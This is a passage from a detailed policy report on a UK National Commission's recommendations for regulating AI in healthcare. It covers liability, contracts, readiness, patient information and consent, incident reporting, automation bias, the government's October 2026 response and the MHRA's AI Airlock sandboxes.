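| Healthcare provider | Choose suitable products, train staff and oversee use | Test the tool on its own X-rays and give radiologists time to read them |
| Professional | Use judgement and report concerns | Examine the image before accepting the AI's result |
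| Regulators | Set expectations and act on problems | Look for similar misses elsewhere; explain what they expect of radiologists |
| Health departments | Support providers and coordinate across the UK | Help the hospital assess its readiness; improve access to redress |

HSSIB, the patient safety investigator, supported this approach and said that managing AI's safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation. The approach would not by itself change who is liable in court, but it could influence a case because courts consider regulatory guidance when they decide what a reasonable professional should have done. For example, if a hospital had never tested an AI tool, a radiologist could point to guidance that required the hospital to test it.

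### What a contract can and cannot do

The Commission recommended contracts that set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. According to HTN, the Commission hoped this would prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

A contract for the Leeds tool could list the X-ray machines the company had tested it on. The hospital could agree to warn the company before buying new machines, and the company could agree to test the tool on images from them before the hospital relied on it. With those two clauses, the hospital and the company might have discovered before any patient was affected that the tool would flag only 82 of every 100 cancers. The contract could also specify who may switch the tool off and how quickly the company must investigate a suspected fault.

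An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, which makes it different from a risk control. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to establish a clear way of recovering money after a claim. Hospitals that agree to carry the risk themselves could face additional liability. Suppliers may resist these terms. In Ireland, Medical Protection has complained that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026).

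A large supplier could use a contract to create a liability sink. If the hospital promised that a clinician would verify every output, the supplier could cite that promise whenever something went wrong, even if clinicians had no time to do the checks. Standard NHS terms would help smaller hospitals resist such clauses, and the NHS already buys much of its software through national frameworks.

An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it cannot pay. One AI Airlock company went into administration, so this is a risk with small developers. Requiring insurance would reduce the risk but add to their costs.

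### Readiness, shared practice and training

The Commission wanted DHSC and the devolved health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox, tailored to particular medical products. Providers would use it to judge whether they can deploy a product, apply the necessary risk controls and set up suitable governance. They would also share their methods and could consult a repository of other providers' practice.

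HSJ's *Trusts could face ‘AI readiness’ test* reported that the Commission had earlier considered a test that hospitals would have to pass before using AI. The toolbox is milder, as providers assess themselves. They would still have to demonstrate readiness to take part in staged authorisation, but an unready hospital might face no barrier to using ordinary products.

The health departments could build on the existing readiness framework and checklist described in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping safer AI adoption*. These distinguish "decision-making readiness", an organisation's ability to make an informed choice about a product given its likely local benefits and harms, from "implementation readiness", its ability to put the product into practice safely. For example, a hospital with a good procurement team might choose an excellent X-ray tool but have nobody to monitor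 it.

The MHRA's summary for health professionals says the recommendations could lead to stronger training, better information about AI tools and support for professional judgement. NHS Resolution says staff training should cover a tool's purpose, data and limitations, and what staff need to tell patients. Records of that training could help a hospital defend a claim.

Radiology already has more specific advice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* asks each department to put one person in charge of monitoring and have them report regularly to the clinical director. Departments should also check that suppliers are meeting their responsibilities, and the college encourages them to share their AI auditing methods. Radiology has used AI for years, so its departments are better placed to do this than a GP surgery with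 its first ambient voice tool.

### Redress for patients

The Commission recommends that DHSC bring together healthcare organisations from England and the devolved authorities to ensure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected".

That wording resembles the test for negligence. It clearly covers the man whose radiologist should have seen the abnormality. It may not cover a patient harmed by an AI error that no clinician could reasonably have caught, unless "care" includes how the software performs. The organisations would have to decide whether it does. They could go further and propose compensation without proof of fault, as the UK already offers for severe injuries from certain vaccines. But someone would have to fund it and decide which injuries AI had caused.

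A UK-wide approach makes sense because patients' rights depend on where they live. NHS Resolution's schemes cover England, while the other nations have their own arrangements for claims. The taskforce's statement covers only England and Wales. The recommendation on redress starts a discussion without saying who should compensate patients or when. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said in the MHRA's press release that patients wanted clear accountability if things go wrong and that the recommendations deliver "exactly" that, which is too strong, at least on redress.

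### The missing recommendation on product liability

Medical Protection's main criticism was that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability laws. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, called this "disappointing". Medical Protection wants new legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. Developers, manufacturers and suppliers would then be liable when defects in their AI cause harm. It argues that this would make AI safer, because developers control the design, and would encourage doctors to use it.

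The argument about incentives is plausible. In support of it, Medical Protection says that matching liability to control has raised safety standards in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices. But those industries also have strict safety regulation, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from liability. Strict liability would also raise developers' insurance costs, which they would probably pass on to the NHS.

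The National Commission could have addressed the issue. Its scope included how to manage and distribute legal liability for harm, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). It may have held back because the 1987 Act covers consumer products in general and the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, was already reviewing the Act. The National Commission could still have supported the change that Medical Protection wanted.

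The Law Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026, four weeks after the Commission reported. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its provisional proposals, several of which would help a family like the one in the X-ray case:

- The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, even if the supplier delivered them as a download.
- In cases where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise.
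- The final deadline for claims, currently ten years after the product was supplied, would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. It would also restart if the producer substantially modified the product.

Under strict liability, the family would not need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the diagnostic tool was defective. If a company accurately advertises that its software finds 90% of cancers, missing one does not prove a defect, because people would expect it to miss some. The case would be stronger if the tool found far fewer cancers than the company claimed, or missed a tumour that similar products reliably find.

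The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law, so patients in Great Britain are unlikely to benefit for some time.

Product liability law may change much sooner in Northern Ireland. Medical Protection expects the EU's new product liability directive to apply there from 9 December 2026. The directive counts standalone AI as a product, covers harm from unsafe updates and stops companies from using contracts to exclude their liability. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Patients in Northern Ireland could therefore have claims against developers that patients in England would not.

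### Whether the NHS can carry its share

How well any of this works depends on the NHS's own capacity, skills and systems, which Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation called the real test. In a separate statement to Healthcare Management, she said policymakers now need to strengthen the infrastructure.

Some of the shortages are in basic infrastructure. The King's Fund, a health think tank, says connectivity was inadequate in 2023 and still does not meet daily demands. It quotes one digital lead who called their hospital's wi-fi "dreadful". A hospital with such poor connectivity may struggle to run an AI tool reliably, let alone collect data on its performance.

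The administrative work could also be considerable. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions are in use at any time, how staff considered the AI's output and how the hospital monitors for drift. A hospital with 20 AI tools, each updated four times a year, would have 80 updates to check and record. If each took a safety officer half a day, the work would take 40 working days a year, not including time spent investigating problems.

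Clinicians also need time to check what AI tools write. A GP who sees 30 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each AI-written summary will spend an hour a day on checks. If the tool saves three minutes of typing per patient, it saves 90 minutes a day, or 30 after checking. A surgery that fills all 90 minutes with extra appointments has in effect decided that nobody will properly check the summaries that carry the GP's name.

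The chairs of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wrote, in the foreword to the findings from its call for evidence, that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation. That is reasonable, since the MHRA cannot supervise every clinic, but it gives hospitals more of the work. Without the money and staff to do it, hospitals could become liability sinks in place of their clinicians.

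The readiness toolbox could make hospitals' position more awkward, because a hospital that honestly records that it cannot monitor a tool, and uses it anyway, creates evidence for a patient's lawyer. Delaying the tool or finding staff to monitor it would be safer, but the hospital could save money by giving itself a better score instead. These assessments would be reliable only if someone outside the hospital checked at least some of them.

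## What patients, users and developers can find out

A family can hardly claim for an AI tool's mistake if they never learn that the hospital used one. In the case of the missed lung cancer, the report sent to the GP might not mention that the radiologist had been reassured by software. The Commission's third chapter covers such gaps in information, which affect patients, the doctors who use AI and the companies that make it.

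### Whether AI was used

Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health and care services, began investigating AI scribes (also called ambient voice technology) after patients told its local branches that the tools were putting errors in their records. YouGov polled 4,039 adults for Healthwatch in April 2026, according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* reported that 89% of those polled were not aware of staff having used a scribe in an NHS appointment in the past year.

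Some of the 89% will have had no appointment that year, and others will have seen a doctor who types their own notes, so the figure does not mean that clinicians recorded nine in ten patients without telling them. To count the patients who were recorded but not told, researchers would have to match people's answers with records of which appointments involved a scribe.

The Patients Association, a charity, asked more broadly about AI in a survey with 243 responses. Almost half of respondents believed AI had played a part in their care, and 71% said it was very important to tell patients about it, according to Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*. The survey was small and probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, so the percentages are a weak guide to patients in general.

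### Being informed and giving consent

A patient is informed if someone tells them that AI is involved in their care. Consent also lets the patient refuse, and the clinic then has to provide the care another way or explain why it cannot.

NHS guidance says services should make patients aware of AI scribes, but health professionals do not need patients to opt in because the tools support their own care. However, *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* reports that 81% of people in a YouGov poll wanted health professionals to seek their explicit consent.

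The guidance fits the usual confidentiality rules, which generally let staff rely on a patient's implied consent to share information for that patient's care, on the assumption that the patient would expect it. That assumption is weaker if the patient doesn't know that software is listening, so telling patients matters legally even when staff don't ask their permission.

The Commission recommended what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed". This would extend to other AI roughly what the guidance already says about scribes, but it would not require the explicit consent that most people in the poll wanted. In the call for evidence, patients asked for involvement and consent, while professionals preferred a proportionate explanation, according to HTN. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, went a little further than the recommendation in Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe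 rollout should include national oversight, report finds*, where she named "meaningful choice" as one of the keys to patient safety.

How much choice a patient can have depends on the product. If a patient refuses an AI scribe, the GP spends a few more minutes typing. A patient who refuses the Leeds company's X-ray tool could have their image read in the ordinary queue, though if they had cancer they might wait longer for the result. A hospital may have no alternative to a scanner that uses AI to build the image. If consent were required for every use of AI, patients would therefore often have to sign a form to get any care at all.

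### What "proportionate" could mean

The MHRA says the recommendations set out a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed as AI becomes more embedded in the NHS, but its announcement does not define the phrase. The table gives one possible interpretation, which does not come from the Commission.

| Use of AI | What the patient might learn, and how |
|---|---|
| Booking appointments or sending reminders | A general notice on the provider's website |
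| Writing up a consultation | The clinician mentions it at the start and will turn it off on request |
| Flagging X-rays that a radiologist also reads | A line in the appointment letter and an entry in the record |
| Reporting normal X-rays with no radiologist | An explanation beforehand and a way to ask for a human review |
| Any product still in an early stage of staged authorisation | An explanation that the product is on limited release, and possibly a request for consent |

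The sensitivity of a conversation matters here as well as clinical risk. In the YouGov poll, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe during routine checks such as a blood pressure reading, compared with 29% for conversations about sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. A scribe that only transcribes is not a medical device, yet a patient about to describe violence at home may care far more about it than about the software in the radiology department. The Commission's recommendation can cover both the scribe and the radiology software.

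One objection is that people stop reading notices they see all the time. Suppose AI plays some part in 20 of the 25 contacts that a patient with diabetes has with the NHS in a year, counting texts and online bookings. If the patient gets the same paragraph about AI all 20 times, they will probably skip the one that concerns a product on limited release. Cookie notices on websites have had a similar effect.

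Hospitals could avoid some of this by notifying patients individually only when they can act on the information, for example by declining the tool or checking a summary for mistakes. For everything else, a public list and an entry in the patient's record would be enough. The record may be more useful than the notice, because a family asking questions six months after an X-ray is unlikely to remember a poster in the waiting room, but the record would still show which tool and version was used.

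Hospitals could also measure whether their notices work, for example by phoning 200 patients the day after their appointments and asking whether AI had been involved. If all 200 had received the notice but only 30 answered correctly, the hospital would have formally met the expectation but informed few of the patients.

### Looking up a device's safety record

A patient who knows the name of a tool can look for it in the MHRA's Public Access Registration Database, a free online register of manufacturers and their registered devices. The database does not include the manufacturer's clinical evidence or incident reports, and patients cannot reliably use it to identify which products use AI. An entry does not mean that anyone has approved the product, because it may be in Class I.

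The Patients Association asked for a public list of approved AI tools that explains what each one does, what its maker has tested it for and what its limitations are. The Commission recommended that the public be able to search easily for safety information about specific AI-enabled medical devices, including any adverse incidents. The MHRA says this would build on tools such as its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which list the suspected side effects that people have reported for each medicine through the Yellow Card scheme.

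These profiles only count reports. To work out how common a side effect is, a reader would also need to know how many people took the medicine and what share of those who had the side effect reported it. A similar page for AI devices could mislead readers for the same reason, as two invented X-ray tools illustrate.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in a year | 40 | 10 |
| X-rays analysed | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
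| Reports per 100,000 X-rays | 2 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that staff report | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents per 100,000 X-rays | 4 | 100 |

Measured by actual incidents per X-ray, Tool B is 25 times as dangerous as Tool A, but a patient who saw only the first row would think Tool A was four times as dangerous as Tool B. Publishing raw counts could also unfairly penalise manufacturers that encourage hospitals to report problems, because they would look worse than those that kept quiet.

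Use is easier to measure for AI than for medicines. The MHRA cannot know how many people took a medicine, but software can count how often it runs, so the agency could require manufacturers to supply that figure and then publish it alongside the incidents. The share of incidents that staff report would still be unknown, so the most informative data to publish may be the regular performance reports that the Commission also recommended, with results for each software version and each main group of patients.

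The proposal covers AI-enabled medical devices, so patients might still not find the product they are most likely to notice, an AI scribe. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises would not appear, even though errors in records prompted Healthwatch to investigate. The Patients Association's proposed list of AI tools could include it.

### What a clinician needs to know about a tool

Clinicians can usually get some information about a tool's accuracy, but one figure may give them the wrong idea. Take the hospital with 20,000 chest X-rays and 200 lung cancers a year, where the tool flags 2,000 images and misses 20 cancers. The supplier could truthfully tell radiologists any of the following:

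- The tool finds 90% of lung cancers.
- Of the patients it flags, 9% have lung cancer.
- Of the patients it does not flag, one in 900 has lung cancer.

A radiologist who knew only the last of these figures might check unflagged images less carefully, although they contain a tenth of all the cancers. Knowing only the second might lead a radiologist to start dismissing flags, because more than nine in ten are false alarms. Radiologists also need to know when the figures don't apply, such as when images come from a type of machine that the company never tested.

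The Commission recommended user-centred design and greater transparency for the people who use devices, according to HTN. User-centred design means studying how people will use a product and testing it with them while the manufacturer can still change it. The Leeds tool, for example, could show a warning or withhold its result when it received an image from an unfamiliar machine. This would alert the radiologist when it mattered, whereas a warning deep in the instructions could be missed. Neil Lawrence, one of the commissioners, said that being honest about a system's uncertainties lets clinicians and patients judge when to question its output.

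Information alone may not be enough, because people tend to follow a machine's advice even when they have the skill to see that it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

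| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment cannot show how much harm over-reliance does in practice, because no patient's care depended on the answers and few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40. A more accurate tool might not make over-reliance less dangerous, because a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in 500 gets very little practice at disagreeing.

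This makes clinician review of every result a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and manufacturers often rely on it. The Commission wants the MHRA to produce human factors guidance on the development, design and testing of AI devices, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). In that guidance, the MHRA could ask manufacturers to plant errors in a realistic test and count how many the users catch. If radiologists working at normal speed caught only eight of 20 planted misses, the manufacturer could not claim that human review made the product safe, and would have to change the design and test again.

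Guidance for manufacturers has less influence over how a tool is used once it has been supplied. ai@cam (2026) points out that regulation can require transparency, but the practices staff develop on wards and in clinics will influence how they use AI. A supplier's sheet on the tool's limits may reach the hospital's procurement team but not a trainee reading X-rays overnight. HSSIB argued that patients and professionals also need easy ways to raise concerns, and the MHRA says the recommendations could make it easier for professionals to give feedback on AI tools.

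### Repeated checks in the NHS

Developers complain less about any single rule than about having to prove the same thing repeatedly. In its submission to the Commission, techUK complained of "duplicative assurance and procurement burdens across the NHS". Its response to the consultation findings, techUK (2026), sets out what it wants instead:

- a way for NHS organisations to reuse an assessment that one of them has already done, along the lines of the government's Innovator Passport
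- a simplified "front door" to the different regulators
- a fast track for low-risk products, with a fuller route for higher-risk ones

The Commission's consultation findings summarise what respondents, including techUK, said. They include a call to address "existing duplication and fragmented oversight", which techUK presents as evidence that its arguments succeeded. Nobody measured how much time the duplication wastes.

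As a rough illustration, suppose 30 hospitals each spend ten working days checking the Leeds company's tool, 300 days in all. Each hospital spends six of those days on facts that are the same everywhere, such as how the software encrypts data and whether the company's safety documents are complete, and the other four on its own machines, patients and staff. If one hospital did the six days' work and the rest accepted it, the total would fall to 126 days.

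The remaining 120 days of local checks can find problems that another hospital's assessment would miss, such as the tool becoming less accurate when one hospital changed its X-ray machines. Reuse also carries a risk, because if the first hospital overlooks a security flaw, 29 others repeat the mistake. It would make sense to use part of the saving to make the shared assessment more thorough.

Companies also find the route to NHS adoption hard to predict. A developer can satisfy the device rules and every NHS checklist and still find that no hospital has a budget for the product. ABHI's regulation director, Steve Lee, welcomed the Commission's focus on "clearer pathways from regulation through to adoption", but these would not give hospitals the money to buy the products.

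### When AI work counts as research

The research regulator, the HRA (2026), told the Commission that organisations need greater clarity about when AI-related activities are research, which rules then apply, and how those rules interact with other regulatory routes.

UK policy broadly defines research as an attempt to produce new knowledge that applies beyond the place where the work was done. This definition worked reasonably well when a company finished its study, obtained approval and then sold the product, but with AI these stages overlap. If a hospital checks an AI X-ray tool against its own confirmed diagnoses to see whether it still works there, that is normally an audit and needs no research ethics approval. If ten hospitals pool the results of such checks to find out whether the tool works less well for some ethnic groups, the work may count as research because it may produce general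 knowledge. If the company then uses the images to retrain its model, the work could be maintenance, product development or research, depending on how someone describes it.

Research approval takes time, and researchers usually ask participants for consent, whereas monitoring usually involves neither. A broad definition of research could slow the monitoring that the Commission wants, while a narrow one could let a company in effect run an experiment without approval or consent. Staged authorisation makes the line between research and monitoring harder to draw because it combines routine care with evidence gathering.

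In its recommendations, the Commission recognises the HRA's role in helping organisations understand these requirements. The HRA has a two-year plan to publish clearer guidance, improve its processes and help developers work out when research rules apply. Worked examples would probably help more than another definition, because developers tend to get stuck on particular cases such as retraining.

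### Early advice and who coordinates it

The Commission recommended "predictable mechanisms" for developers to talk to regulators early, and educational resources on the regulatory process. Advice is most valuable before a company has spent its money. If the Leeds company learned at the design stage that the claim "rules out lung cancer" would require a much larger study than "flags possible lung cancer", it could choose its claim accordingly. Learning this two years later might put it out of business. Small firms would benefit most, because they rarely employ regulatory specialists.

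The value of the advice depends on whether a company can rely on it. Approved bodies make their own decisions, so one could reject evidence that the MHRA had called adequate. If the MHRA bound itself to its early advice, it might have to honour an opinion about a product that had since changed. One compromise would be written advice that holds as long as the product's intended purpose and design stay the same. The MHRA could also publish anonymised answers so that other companies with the same question would not need a meeting.

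Developers can already get shared advice from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which the Health Research Authority developed with other organisations. Its website lists the checks they need to pass but does not combine them, so techUK still wants a single point of entry.

HTN and the Health Research Authority (HRA) describe the Commission's approach as coordinating the overlapping checks while leaving them with separate organisations. The HRA says it would keep its own responsibilities and work with the MHRA and others to develop "better-connected" routes through the system. In October its chief executive said it would help keep regulatory and research governance arrangements "clear, proportionate and connected".

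Keeping the main checks separate is defensible, because whether a tool works, whether a study treats its participants fairly and whether the NHS should pay are different questions. A single body responsible for all three might excuse a poorly designed study because the product looked promising. This does not justify having 30 hospitals each ask how the same software encrypts data. Coordination could remove most of that repetition, but only if hospitals accept one another's assessments. A hospital that remains legally responsible for its patients' safety has good reason to do its own checks unless the NHS makes clear who is responsible when a shared assessment is wrong.

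## The government's response of October 2026 and progress since

On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations, 26 days after the Commission published them. Its 42-page response sets out initial steps for every recommendation, according to the MHRA. The government promised to publish an implementation roadmap with full timelines and responsibilities by spring 2027, followed by regular progress updates.

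Ministers agreed to all 44 changes before publishing who would carry out each one. They had only 26 days to cost them, which may be why the details are still to come. The MHRA has published two roadmaps before, one for software in 2022 and one for medical devices in general in 2024. Work promised in the first was still unfinished when the Commission reported.

### Firm and tentative promises

The response has ten priority areas. The table shows the main promises in the MHRA's announcement, starting with those that have dates. The last two rows cover gaps for which the announcement contains no specific promise, although the response includes a first step for each recommendation.

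| Gap | Promise | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules make updates difficult | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | MHRA | By December 2026 |
| Unclear boundaries and risk classes | A consultation on which AI products are devices and how to classify them | MHRA | Begins in 2027 |
| Problems in use go unnoticed | Tests of monitoring in AI Airlock phase 3 | MHRA, with government funding | First participants chosen in November 2026; funding for three years |
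| Some evidence emerges only in real use | Explore staged authorisation | Government | No date |
| Patients may lack redress | Work with partners to improve access to it | Government | No date |
| Products may serve some groups badly | Work with partners so that all communities share the benefits | Government | No date |
| Patients may not know that AI is involved | Keep patients informed | Government | No date |
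| The MHRA's enforcement powers are too weak | Timeline to follow in the roadmap | To be confirmed | Roadmap due by spring 2027 |
| Providers may not be ready, and staff may carry too much responsibility | Timeline to follow in the roadmap | To be confirmed | Roadmap due by spring 2027 |

The firm commitments are the first three rows and the roadmap itself. Anyone will be able to check whether the MHRA has published its guidance or opened its consultation. But none of these commitments changes the law, and a consultation may leave the existing rules in place.

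The government made a much weaker promise on staged authorisation, which it agreed only to explore. It could do so for two years, decide that hospitals cannot supervise new products safely, and still have kept its word. Some caution is sensible, because nobody has yet settled who would judge whether a hospital is ready or what evidence a product would need to reach the next stage. But staged authorisation would do more than any other proposal to get new tools to patients sooner, and companies cannot plan around it without a date.

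*Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026) quotes the government's broader commitment to "developing a world-leading agile approach". It would be hard to establish whether the government had achieved this ambition.

The government also promised to coordinate the work across the UK. Because health services are devolved, the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast would have to agree to a readiness toolbox for hospitals or a common way of telling patients about AI.

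### The guide for patients, professionals, providers and companies

On the same day, the MHRA published four explainers, each seven or eight pages long, for patients and the public, health professionals, healthcare providers and industry. The MHRA says they set out what the recommendations "could mean in practice". That includes clearer information and more opportunities to raise concerns for patients, and better evidence about AI tools and clearer responsibilities for professionals.

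The word "could" is accurate because accepting the recommendations gave none of these groups new legal rights or duties. A GP who uses an ambient voice tool has the same responsibilities as before 6 October, and a patient has no new right to refuse it. The explainers may still help people who want to answer the 2027 consultation, since most patients and many clinicians will never read the full report.

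### What the guidance on updates can change

The guidance on managing changes is the earliest of the promised documents. It matters to manufacturers such as the hypothetical Leeds company, which has to decide whether retraining its X-ray tool for new machines is a "significant" change. Clear examples could settle that question quickly. They could also make it less likely that the answer depends on which approved body a company has hired.

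The MHRA promised only draft guidance, which companies and approved bodies may be reluctant to rely on because it could change. Guidance also cannot let a manufacturer make future updates without a new review if the law requires one. The legal route for planned changes is still in draft and will probably take effect in June 2027. Until then, the Leeds company could use the guidance to judge a particular update, but could not have a series of updates authorised in advance.

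The draft route excludes Class I software, so its makers would gain less. They could learn good practice from the guidance, but no approved body would check whether they had followed it.

### How long new risk classes and fines would take

Ministers can introduce new risk classes under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, but only after a public consultation and a vote in both Houses of Parliament, which cannot normally amend the draft regulations. Manufacturers usually get a transition period before new requirements apply.

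The table compares the current reform with an optimistic timetable for new classes. The dates in the last column are estimates based on the pace of the current reform's later stages, not a government plan.

| Step | Reform now in progress | New classes, if all goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 2021 | First half of 2027 |
| Government response | June 2022 | Early 2028 |
| Draft regulations | May 2026 | Mid-2028 |
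| Approval by Parliament | December 2026 (expected) | End of 2028 |
| Rules take effect | June 2027 (expected) | Mid-2029 |

On this timetable, the program that suggests drug doses could stay in Class I until 2029, nearly three years after the Commission reported. If the new classes took as long as the current reform, about six years from consultation to coming into force, they would apply from 2033. The parliamentary stages take up little of that time. The longest delay in the current reform was the nearly four years between the government's response and the draft regulations, so starting the drafting early would save the most time.

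The consultation also overlaps with the current reform. If the draft regulations take effect in June 2027 without further changes, they will generally leave standalone software in Class I while the MHRA is asking whether it belongs there. Manufacturers would have to adapt to these rules while commenting on their replacement. Ministers could avoid this by removing software classification from the draft, but patients would then go without any improvements in those provisions for the next few years.

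Fines could come before the new classes, because ministers could build on the civil penalties in the 2021 Act. However, the Act requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a high standard for a failing such as a surveillance report that is too vague to be useful. Lowering the standard would probably require Parliament to amend the Act, and the amending bill would have to compete for parliamentary time with the government's other bills.

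### AI Airlock phase 3

The MHRA opened applications for the third phase of its regulatory sandbox on the day of the response. This phase concentrates on post-market surveillance and the oversight of devices throughout their lives, whereas the earlier phases each covered several regulatory problems.

More kinds of applicant can now take part. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, they include academics and developers of "related, innovative solutions" as well as device manufacturers. This could help because a hospital may need monitoring software that works with tools from several companies, and a manufacturer has little reason to build software that monitors its competitors' products. The MHRA planned to select a first group in November 2026 and had not named any participants by 9 November.

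Phase 3 could do most good by answering questions the earlier phases left open, such as how much monitoring is enough and who has to act on a warning. The MHRA says funding over several years will allow longer tests. Longer tests are particularly important for monitoring, because a decline in accuracy takes time to detect.

The Leeds company's tool shows why. Suppose the hospital where its miss rate rose from 10% to 18% sees 200 lung cancers a year.

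| | Three months (50 cancers) | One year (200 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses expected at the old rate | 5 | 20 |
| Misses expected at the new rate | 9 | 36 |
| Chance of at least that many (9 or 36) at the old rate | About 6% | Less than 0.1% |

A three-month trial would probably leave the hospital unsure whether the tool had got worse. A year's figures would usually be enough to tell, but by then the tool would have missed about 16 more cancers than before. A longer sandbox test could help the MHRA work out whether pooled results or simpler weekly figures would reveal a decline sooner.

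The sandbox's expansion has a modest budget of £3.6 million, which Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reported before the phase 2 results came out. If this covers the three years the government announced in October, it comes to £1.2 million a year. That might pay for a small team to test a few products carefully, but it would not pay for hospitals across the country to start monitoring the AI products they use.

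### The new Airlock for mental health

On 23 November the MHRA and NICE, which evaluates technologies for the NHS, opened a separate sandbox for AI in mental health. Wellcome, a health research charity, is funding it as part of a programme that began in 2023. The sandbox will build on the Commission's recommendations, according to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

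Developers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will work with the two organisations on what evidence these products need. The products range from AI that offers therapy to virtual reality treatments with AI built in. NICE will use its Health Technology Assessment Lab, where it can test new evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions. Because the sandbox involves NICE from the start, a company might not have to collect one set of evidence to show that its product is safe and then another to show that the NHS should pay for it.

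The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The sandbox can help a company learn what it must prove if, for example, it wants its chatbot to treat depression. It is less likely to include a general chatbot that people use when they feel depressed, because a company that makes no medical claims has little reason to apply.

Earlier in 2026, the MHRA published free advice for people choosing a product themselves. It lists five things to look for, including what the company claims the product does, who it is for and what evidence supports it. The advice is sensible, but someone in distress may be unable to judge whether a company's study was any good.

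### Cooperation with the United States

Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, presented the agency's plans to American companies on 20 October at a conference run by AdvaMed, the US trade association for device makers. In a statement the day before, she said that the UK was "moving from policy into practice" and gave the AI Airlock as an example. The statement, reprinted as *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), also mentions new partnerships with NHS London and a large hospital trust in Manchester. These could give the MHRA more places to test how hospitals monitor AI, though both partners are in big cities and may have more specialists than a small rural hospital.

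RAPS's *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era* reports that the MHRA had just adopted a strategy that runs to 2030. Under the strategy, the MHRA plans a new Centre for AI and Digital Health and better data on devices, including ways to trace them. Better tracing would help the MHRA identify which versions hospitals are using, as the Commission recommended. The MHRA also aims to set a "global standard" for regulating medical technology and AI by 2030. On the optimistic timetable above, the new risk classes would have been in force for only a few months by then.

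Under a programme announced in June, the MHRA and its American counterpart, the FDA, will each have a liaison official for the other. The MHRA is recruiting its liaison for Washington. The two agencies will still make their own decisions, but they are looking at ways to rely on each other's work. Digital Health's *UK and US strengthen partnership on MedTech regulation* (2026) reported in April that they would explore mutual recognition, which would reduce duplicate work for manufacturers.

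Britain plans to go further for some American products. BIVDA, the trade association for makers of diagnostic tests, reports that Britain intends to open new routes from 2027 for devices that trusted foreign regulators have approved. They would cover all three of the FDA's main routes to market:

- 510(k) clearance, for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale
- De Novo classification, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk
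- premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices

These routes could bring useful products to British patients sooner and save the MHRA from repeating a competent review. However, that review may not show how well a product would perform in British hospitals. For example, the FDA might have examined an X-ray tool tested only on American patients and machines. BIVDA says that the MHRA plans to balance quick access with safeguards for patients. Requiring early performance results from British hospitals would be one suitable safeguard, and it would also fit the Commission's emphasis on monitoring.

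Any stricter pre-sale checks that result from the 2027 consultation would not apply to these products or to CE-marked ones. Monitoring rules can cover both, so they may be the most important part of the reform for most products on the British market.

### Reactions to the response

Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, said that he was "delighted" and that the government had listened to the more than 12,000 people who shaped the recommendations. He called the choice of subjects for Airlock phase 3 an "early sign of that shift in practice", according to Healthcare Today. Robinson reported that his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, also welcomed the decision. Both helped write the recommendations, so their approval shows that they think the government has accepted the Commission's approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach will work.

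Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority, also welcomed the response, but said the benefits of AI would depend on keeping the confidence of patients and the public. James Frith, the health innovation minister, said the government was "acting now by accepting in full all 44 recommendations". However, the government had also accepted the need for better software rules in 2022 and was slow to introduce them.

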